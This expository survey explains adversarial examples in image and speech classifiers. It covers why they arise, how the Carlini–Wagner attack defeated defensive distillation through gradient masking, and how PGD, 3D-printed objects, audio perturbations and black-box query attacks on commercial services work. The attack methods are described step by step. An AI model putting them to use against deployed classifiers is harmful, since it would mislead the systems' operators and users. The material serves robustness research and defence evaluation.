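Suppose, for example, that data are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface. The errors are hardest to reach if they form a single round cap. Even then, half of the surface is within about 0.07 of an error, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. In 10,000 dimensions, that 0.07 shrinks to about 0.02.

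This conclusion depends on the even spread. Photographs occupy a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible images, so the calculation does not apply to them directly. Ilyas and colleagues add that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets, which would be impossible if the barrier were universal.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that learning a robust classifier can take more training data than learning an accurate one. In one of their models, each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d.

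For example, suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, each averaging +1 or −1 depending on the class, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier that uses one training example as its weights is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the noise in the weights largely cancels over so many coordinates. But an attacker can choose changes that match this noise, so that their effects add up instead of cancelling. The average size of a weight is about 4.1, so changing each coordinate by 0.5 shifts the score by about 20,000, twice its normal value of 10,000. If the classifier averages 100 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 0.5, and the average size of a weight falls to about 1. The same attack then shifts the score by only about 5,000, and the classifier is still nearly always right.

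In this model, adversarial examples arise from gaps in what the classifier has learned, so they should be of little use as training examples for the wrong class, but the experiment with mislabelled pictures showed that they are useful. Ilyas and colleagues still consider the two accounts compatible, because a classifier that isn't allowed to use fragile features learns less from each example and so needs more of them.

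A newer geometric account concerns what a particular network has learned. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. They estimated that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in almost every direction through the space of images and passes close to most pictures of other things.

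The researchers compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. This agrees with their explanation but does not show which property causes the other. The measurement also comes close to restating the problem, because if a short search can turn almost any noise image into one the network confidently labels "cat", the resulting images will vary in nearly as many directions as the noise did. Even so, the result shows that a network's confident errors are not confined to a few unusual kinds of image. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had the same property, and its regions were just as large for gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

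### Features that share space

In 2025, two groups traced adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it has to represent 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature then slightly activates others. If the layer represents feature i by the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and activates it with strength aᵢ, the reading for feature j is

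aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ).

When features overlap, each active feature adds a little to the readings for the others. The sum of these additions, called interference, usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. For example, if 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, activating each with strength 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for j, even though j is absent. These small contributions add up just as the pixel changes do in the linear account.

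Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made features active less often, the models used more superposition (representing more features than they have dimensions) and generally became easier to attack. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is weaker because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in it to test whether it caused vulnerability. They found only that a second model, trained to break the network's signals down into features, made smaller errors on more robust versions of ResNet18, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

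Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In a simple artificial task, they calculated the best perturbation from the arrangement of the features. A gradient attack found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is an exact match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

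They also used this task to explain transfer. If features occurred independently in the training data, networks with different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the features, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

The effect was less clear in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues forced a CIFAR-10 network to represent its ten classes in just two dimensions. The overlaps between classes then predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples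 but not necessary.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Linearity, non-robust features and superposition can all contribute to the same adversarial example. Linearity describes how small changes add up, non-robust features are patterns in the data that those changes can imitate, and superposition is one way a network can become sensitive to the changes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that networks trained on adversarial examples drop non-robust features, which reduces superposition because fewer features share the available dimensions.

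The accounts differ on what would make a network robust. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, a larger network trained in the ordinary way would still learn them and remain vulnerable. If superposition is the main cause, enough extra dimensions should help even with the same data, because whether a feature is fragile can depend on how the network represents it, as Stevinson and colleagues argue. A direct test would vary superposition in a full-sized network while keeping the data fixed, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

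The explanations also lead to different predictions about transfer. If adversarial examples come from shared features or shared arrangements, attacks should transfer best between models that have learned similar things. The theorems about high dimensions show only that every classifier has errors nearby, not why two classifiers should make the same ones. Attacks that exploit bugs in one set of weights should not transfer at all. The results of Crawford and colleagues suggest that real attacks exploit both shared features and bugs, so a defence that removes only one would leave the other for an attacker to exploit.

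## How does the Carlini–Wagner attack work, and why did it defeat defensive distillation?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, where it cut the success rate of a strong attack from about 95% to 0.5%. Within a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had developed an attack that succeeded on every image they tried, with or without the defence. Distillation had mostly disabled the calculation that the older attack relied on, without removing the adversarial examples themselves.

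### Defensive distillation

Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network. A smaller network learns from the probabilities that the large one gives each class, which carry more information than a single correct label. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and changed the softmax function by dividing every logit by a constant T, called the temperature:

probability of class i = e^(Zᵢ/T) ÷ the sum of e^(Zⱼ/T) over all classes j.

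At a temperature of 1, this is the ordinary softmax, which turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At a temperature of 100, the same logits give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defence has four steps.

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, called soft labels.
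3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

A badly written 7 might have a soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", so the second network learns that the image resembles both digits. Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother network, whose output changes less when the input changes slightly. They also showed that, if the logits stay the same, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to every pixel. They believed the network would remain less sensitive when the temperature was set back to 1, because the weights don't change, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

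They tested the defence with the saliency map attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class while changing as few pixels as possible. It uses gradients to estimate how each pixel affects each class, picks the pair of pixels that best favours the target class over the others, changes both by a large amount, and repeats. They counted an attempt as a failure if it needed to change more than 112 of the input's numbers. They took 100 images from each of two data sets and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on the MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

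The high temperature mattered far more than the soft labels. When Papernot and colleagues distilled a network at temperature 1, it still learned from soft labels, but the attack succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) later trained a single network at a high temperature without a teacher, then set the temperature back to 1. They found it was about as resistant as a distilled network.

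Papernot and colleagues warned that distillation might be vulnerable to other attacks, but argued that it would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be nearly optimal against any model and attackers had no clear way to adapt them.

### Why the older attacks failed

During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100. This pushes the network to make its logits about 100 times larger so that it can still produce confident probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at temperature 100. The fourth step of the defence removes the division, but the logits stay large.

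Suppose an ordinary network gives an image the logits (5, 3, 1). Softmax turns them into 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If a distilled network gives (500, 300, 100), the second probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the third about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Most neural-network programs use 32-bit numbers, which can't represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0.

The gradients then disappear as well. If a class has probability p, the slope of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). For the first class, this slope is 0.867 × 0.133, or about 0.115, in the ordinary network and zero in the distilled one. An attack that relies on the slopes of the probabilities therefore can't identify which pixels to change.

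But multiplying all the logits by 100 never changes which one is highest. If distillation did nothing else, the network would give every image the same label as before, and each adversarial example would be exactly as close to the original image. A distilled network is trained from scratch, so the borders between labels do move somewhat, but the large logits don't make it more robust. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

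Papernot and colleagues had seen the gradients vanish in their own tests. With distillation at temperature 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother.

Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), with only small changes to the saliency map attack. They restored the gradients by dividing the logits by the temperature T again before calculating them, and they simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST digits, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time against a network distilled at temperature 100, and changed about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The comparison slightly favours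 the attacker on the distilled network, because the attack was adapted to that network, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

The original saliency map attack, which used the logits directly, fails on distilled networks for a different reason. It treats all changes in logits as equally important. If brightening a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack leaves the pixel alone, even though the network has no chance of predicting the least likely class. According to Carlini and Wagner, larger logits make this flaw worse.

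### Building the L2 attack

In their main paper, Carlini and Wagner designed a new attack that would also find closer adversarial examples on ordinary networks. They started from the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, which is to find the smallest change δ that makes the classifier give the image x + δ the target label t. In place of the condition on the label, they used a function f that falls to zero as the target class catches up with its strongest rival:

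f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives the gap the attacker has to close. The constant κ (kappa), which is zero or positive, sets how far above that highest logit the attack tries to push the target's logit.

Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the third class is the target. The largest other logit is 5, so f starts at 5 − 1 = 4. If the attack moves the logits to (4, 3, 3), f falls to 1. At (3.5, 3, 3.5), the first and third classes are tied and f is 0. With κ = 0, f can't fall below 0, so the search gains nothing by going past the tie. With κ = 2, f keeps falling until the target leads by 2, for example at (3, 2.5, 5), where f = −2.

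This function also works when the logits are large. With logits of (500, 300, 100), f starts at 400 and its slopes are 100 times steeper, but they still point in a useful direction.

The attack then minimises the squared distance and f together:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance. (In the formula of Szegedy and colleagues, c multiplied the distance instead.) Suppose an image has a single adjustable number r, and f falls steadily from 4 to 0 as r rises from 0 to 0.2, then stays at 0. The program minimises r² + c·max(4 − 20r, 0). With c = 0.01, the solution is r = 0.1, which is too small to change the label. With c = 0.02 or more, the solution is r = 0.2, exactly at the border. If cross-entropy replaced f, raising c could push r past the border, because cross-entropy keeps falling after the label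 has changed.

On real images, too large a c still makes the result worse, because the first steps of the search lower f quickly without keeping the distance small. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying a smaller value after each success and a larger one after each failure. Choosing c this way gave a distance within 5% of the one produced by the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

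To keep the pixels valid, the attack replaces each pixel with a formula that can't leave the permitted range:

new pixel = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the new pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives about 0.98. The program can therefore search over all values of w without ever having to correct a pixel. Carlini and Wagner also tried two simpler methods. One cuts pixels back to the limit after every step, which can disturb optimisers that use information from earlier steps. The other applies the cut inside the function f, where a pixel far outside the range has no slope to bring it back. With a good f, the choice of method made little difference, though cutting back after every step gave slightly smaller changes on average than tanh.

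The search uses Adam, a standard version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each coordinate based on recent gradients. Two other versions of gradient descent found equally good examples but took longer. Because any such search can settle on a solution that isn't the best, the attack can start several times from random points near the original image. Finally, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. If rounding makes the attack fail, the program adjusts one pixel at a time until it works again.

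### The choice of objective

Carlini and Wagner chose the function f by experiment. They compared seven candidates on 1,000 random cases, combining each with the three ways of keeping pixels valid. Five used the softmax probabilities. These included cross-entropy, the gap between the target's probability and its strongest rival's, a smoothed version of that gap, and how far the target's probability fell below one half. The other two used the logits. They were the logit gap described above, with κ = 0, and a smoothed version of it.

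The logit gap did best overall. Carlini and Wagner describe a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst candidates, and they name cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, as the worst. In their measurements, however, cross-entropy succeeded every time, and its distortion for random target classes was only about 25% larger than that of the logit gap. Three objectives based on probabilities were much less reliable, with success rates between 44% and 74% for random targets.

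Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to the constant c. They found that the target's logit rises almost steadily along a straight line from an original image to an adversarial one. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the original image and steep near the border. The average slope was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. As a result, c must be huge for the search to start moving (it averaged a million for one of the unreliable objectives), but the same c is far too large once the curve steepens.

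Carlini and Wagner apply the same reasoning to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there because cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the probability, which largely cancels the flat part of the curve. This may be why cross-entropy succeeded every time while the other three functions often failed.

### The L0 and L-infinity attacks

L0 distance is the number of changed pixels, and a count has no gradient. The L0 attack therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly, reducing the set of pixels it may change. After each success, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f. It restores the pixel that contributed least, excludes it from further changes, and runs the L2 attack again from the previous solution. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack uses the last set of pixels that succeeded. The saliency map attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

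L-infinity does have a gradient, but only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the search reduces the first and may let the second grow past it, then reverses on the next step, and so makes hardly any progress. The L-infinity attack instead sets a limit τ (tau) and penalises every pixel that exceeds it:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + the sum over all pixels of max(δᵢ − τ, 0).

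In this published formula, δᵢ has to mean the size of the change, since otherwise darkening a pixel would add no penalty. The limit starts at 1. Each time the program finds a solution in which every pixel's change is within the limit, it multiplies the limit by 0.9 and tries again.

On ordinary networks, the three attacks succeeded on every image tested. With a random target class, the L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the better version of the saliency map attack changed 45 and 58. The gains were smaller for L-infinity, where an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method was already almost as good. The iterative method did better in one case, the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, where its largest change was 0.0078 and theirs was 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones. On ImageNet,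 they could make the Inception v3 network give any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, one step on the 256-level scale.

An attack that always succeeds may still miss a closer adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) checked for this with Reluplex, a program that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Reluplex is so slow that they had to use a tiny MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, and in the main L-infinity test it finished only 38 of 90 searches. In those 38 cases, the distance found by the attack averaged 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. The attack was usually close, but in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% to 40% closer than the one it had found.

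### The attack on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner then rebuilt the distilled networks at temperature 100, using the same design as Papernot and colleagues. All three attacks again succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distance for random target classes.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
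| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is a fair judgement of its security, although distillation increased the L2 change needed for an attack by a quarter on MNIST and by about 80% on CIFAR-10. Even after that increase, the change on CIFAR-10 is tiny. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by fewer than three brightness steps, compared with one and a half for the undistilled network.

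Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the average distance the L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). If a higher temperature had made the networks more robust, this distance would have grown.

### High-confidence examples and transfer

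An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and hoping that they transfer, meaning that they fool the distilled network too. Szegedy and colleagues had found that examples transfer more often if they go well past the first network's decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner used the constant κ to push them further past it. With κ = 20, the target class's logit on the first network must exceed every other logit by at least 20.

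They first tested this with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled network was somewhat harder, but stronger examples still succeeded, with the share reaching 100% at κ = 40.

Other attacks that ignore the defended network's gradients led to the same conclusion. Papernot, McDaniel and others found in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) that examples made on a substitute network could evade distillation. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), uses only the model's final label, and distilled networks were not significantly more robust to it.

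Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it both with a strong direct attack and with high-confidence examples transferred from an undefended model. The transfer test can expose gradient masking even if the defence blocks every gradient. Passing it is weaker evidence, since an example may fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Did it take such a strong attack?

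In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel published new results in support of their defence. They attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits with the fast gradient sign method, allowing each pixel to change by 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the digits with an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% with a network distilled at temperature 100. They didn't discuss the repaired saliency map attack.

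Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found a simple reason for such results. The gradients in their own distilled MNIST networks had rounded to zero, so the fast gradient sign method left the digits unchanged. Some or all of the few successes in Papernot and McDaniel's test may therefore have been digits that the network misclassified anyway, since a distilled network in the original study got about 1% of unaltered digits wrong. The apparent robustness disappeared when Ross and Doshi-Velez used examples made on other networks, and when they used a targeted version of the method, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

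Katzir and Elovici explained why the targeted version succeeds. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability minus its label, where the label is 1 for the class in the loss and 0 for the others. In the example with logits (500, 300, 100), the stored probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. An attacker trying to raise the loss for the first class has no gradient to follow, because all three slopes are 0. If he tries to lower the loss for the third class instead, the slopes are 1, 0 and −1, so the attack works.

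Carlini and Wagner also trained a network to tell two digits apart. With only two classes, moving away from the correct class is the same as moving towards the other, so the targeted and untargeted versions of the fast gradient sign method would change the image identically in exact arithmetic. Only the targeted version fooled the distilled network, so rounding must have protected it against the untargeted one. The saliency map attack is also targeted, but it fails because it needs pixels that lower the correct class's probability, and the slope of that probability is zero.

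These findings show that a simple attack could break distillation, contrary to a common belief. They appear to conflict with Carlini and Wagner, who report that all the earlier attacks failed, including a targeted fast gradient sign method. The way the program calculates the loss could explain the conflict. Calculating it directly from the logits gives the usable slopes above, but they are lost if the program first rounds the target's probability to zero and then takes its logarithm.

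Katzir and Elovici also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn, because attacks and learning use the same kind of gradient. This doesn't follow. An attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change the image, but a robust network could still require a change so large that the image no longer belongs to its original class.

Dividing the logits by T restored the saliency map attack. Carlini and Wagner expected it to restore the fast gradient sign method too, but they report that distillation remained effective against it and that they could not explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's report at this point, but the report doesn't mention dividing the logits. Their targeted version of the method was weak even against an ordinary MNIST network, reaching a random target on only 42% of digits.

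In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) later accepted that attackers could evade distillation. They named gradient masking as one cause and noted that attackers could also transfer adversarial examples from undefended networks. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. They tested it only on MNIST, where it stopped many small perturbations, but attacks of the Carlini–Wagner type could still succeed at certain settings of κ.

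## How does the same method extend to other data, other limits and less access?

The Carlini–Wagner attack has three parts, and an attacker can replace any of them and keep the rest. The first is a score for the attacker's goal, such as the gap between the target class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. The second is a set of permitted changes, such as any change that leaves a valid image, with smaller changes preferred. The third is a search procedure that improves the score within that set, such as gradient descent on the pixels.

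An attack on speech recognition needs a new score because the model's output is a sentence. An attack that uses a printed object has to work from many camera angles. An attacker who can't see the model's parameters needs a search method that doesn't require the true gradient.

### A fixed limit instead of the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change that produces the target class. Often a researcher only wants to know whether any change within a limit ε causes an error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack to use for this. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

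1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Calculate the input gradient of the loss for the correct label.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

If Π stands for the correction in step 4 and J for the loss, each round computes

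xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α sign(∇J(xₖ))).

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. If its slope stays positive, the pixel reaches 0.53 after three steps and stays there. If the slope changes sign because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves back, which can't happen in the one-step method.

Extra steps matter most against a network that is hard to fool. Mądry and colleagues tested several attacks on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on adversarial examples. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a limit of 8/255, the fast gradient sign method reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. When they replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner objective and ran 30 steps, accuracy was 46.8%. Cross-entropy did no worse here, although Carlini and Wagner had found it inferior. This is probably because a fixed limit removes the constant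 c, which Carlini and Wagner had blamed for cross-entropy's poor results.

Like other gradient searches, PGD can miss the highest loss within the limit. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The conjecture also doesn't address gradient masking, which stops PGD as well.

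PGD gives the model's accuracy at one limit, and the researcher has to run it again for another. The Carlini–Wagner attack gives a distance for every image, from which the researcher can work out the share of images that fail at any limit, but it takes far more computation. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Wieland Brendel and colleagues counted about 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations per image for the Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet-50, while a typical PGD run needs 20 to 100 gradient calculations.

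### Objects seen from many angles

An adversarial image usually stops working if somebody prints it and photographs it from a different angle, because the camera changes every pixel. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including such changes in the score. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the input x′ that maximises

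the average over t of [log P(target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and P is the probability that the model assigns to the target class. d is the distance between the altered and original objects after the same transformation, and λ sets its weight. The program can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a random sample of views and follows their average gradient.

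Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.001 from the side, while another gives 0.6 from both. The average logarithm is −3.46 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the search selects the second, which works from both angles.

For solid objects, the attacker changes the texture, the colours on the surface. In a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the attacker can easily carry the gradient back from the picture to the texture. Athalye and colleagues made 200 such textures for ten computer models of objects, choosing a random target class for each texture. The Inception v3 network gave the target class for 83.4% of simulated views on average, compared with 96.4% for flat images.

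They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". For these, they also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors. They took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints.

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

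The network had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Two objects are a small sample, and the attackers had full access to the network, but the result showed that a change of viewpoint is not enough protection. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of transformations. The average colour difference per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the simulated solid objects than for the flat images.

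### Speech

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, transcribed them as a phrase of the attacker's choice. They counted an attack as a success only if the transcription matched the phrase exactly.

A recording is a list of 16,000 numbers per second, which an attacker can change as freely as pixels. The score is harder to define. DeepSpeech makes 50 predictions per second, each giving a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. It then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks, so that "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". Many sequences produce the same phrase. The network's training loss, called CTC loss, adds up the probabilities of all of them and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. Carlini and Wagner used this loss as their score and solved

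minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·CTC loss(x + δ, target phrase), with the loudness of δ below a limit τ.

After each success, the program lowers τ and continues, much as their L-infinity attack on images does. They measured distortion in decibels as 20·log₁₀ of the ratio of the change's loudest point to the recording's loudest point, so more negative values mean a quieter change.

They took 100 recordings from the Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong phrases for each. The attack succeeded every time, with an average distortion of −31 dB. This means the change peaked at about 3% of the recording's peak amplitude, which they compare to the background noise in a quiet room while somebody is talking. Distortion was between −15 and −45 dB for 95% of the examples. One example took about an hour on a single graphics processor, or a few minutes each when the processor worked on ten at once.

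The same attack could make the network transcribe five-second clips of classical music as speech, with a change of −20 dB. Making it transcribe audio as silence was easiest, and a change below −45 dB was enough.

A second version brought the average distortion down to −38 dB. It keeps one sequence of symbols fixed and applies a function like the logit gap to each prediction, each with its own constant c, because some letters are harder to produce than others. However, it works reliably only if the system picks the most likely symbol at each point. If the system compares many candidate transcriptions, the result is often close to the target phrase but doesn't match it exactly.

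These recordings no longer worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. A little random noise also stopped them from working, but Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion, or examples that survived MP3 compression by allowing about 15 dB more.

A single step of the fast gradient sign method could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase, but could not make it produce a transcription the attacker had chosen. The loss fell at first along the gradient and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples does not hold for audio.

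### Attacking a copy

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues attacked commercial services using substitute models trained on the labels those services returned. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, which automatically trained a classifier on them, and then attacked that classifier only by submitting images and reading the labels.

Papernot and colleagues started with a few images, had the target label them, and trained a first substitute on the results. They used the substitute's gradients to find the direction in which its output for each image changed fastest. They then moved a copy of each image a step in that direction, had the target label the new images, and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the number of images and concentrated the queries where they would teach the substitute most about the target's borders. When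 they used random noise for the additional queries, the substitutes did not learn.

The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 images over six rounds. The substitute was only 67% accurate on real test digits, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and an ε of 0.3. It misclassified 84.24% when the researchers started with 150 digits from the MNIST test set instead. MetaMind had measured its classifier's ordinary accuracy at 94.97%, so a few of these errors would have happened anyway. The same approach caused error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

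The attacker doesn't need to know the target's design. Papernot and colleagues tried nine designs for the substitute, and the share of examples that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%. They considered the effect of the design limited, but a poor guess can make the attack noticeably less successful.

Once an attacker has a substitute model, each new adversarial example requires no further queries to the target. But these attacks were untargeted and used small images. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, note that examples made on a substitute do not always transfer to the target, especially in targeted attacks. They and others therefore queried the target itself throughout the search for adversarial examples.

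### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns a probability for every class, an attacker can measure the slope for each pixel. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack in this way. To estimate the slope of the objective f for pixel i, they raise the pixel slightly, lower it slightly, and compute

[f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] ÷ 2h,

where h is 0.0001 and eᵢ stands for a change to pixel i alone.

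ZOO uses the logarithms of the probabilities because the logits are hidden. The difference between two logarithms equals the difference between the two logits, because the sum in the softmax formula cancels. With logits of 5 and 1, for example, both differences are 4. The attacker therefore recovers the original objective unless the service rounds the probabilities.

The method needs many queries. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 numbers, and each needs two queries, so one full gradient takes 536,406. ZOO reduces the number of queries by updating only 128 numbers at a time, concentrating on the parts of the image that seem to matter most, and searching for a coarse perturbation that it enlarges to fit the image. Chen and colleagues report that ZOO was about as effective as the original white-box attack, but slower.

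Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies, adds and subtracts a random pattern u and estimates the gradient as

the average over many u of [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)]·u ÷ 2σ,

where P is the target class's probability and σ is a small number. Patterns that raise the probability count positively and those that lower it count negatively. The estimate is rough, but PGD uses only the sign of each slope and takes many steps, so some errors do little harm.

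Researchers attacked an Inception v3 network with a random target class for each image and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. When they could see all the probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few top classes. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of their published examples took about 20,000 queries over some 170 gradient steps, which is about 120 queries per step.

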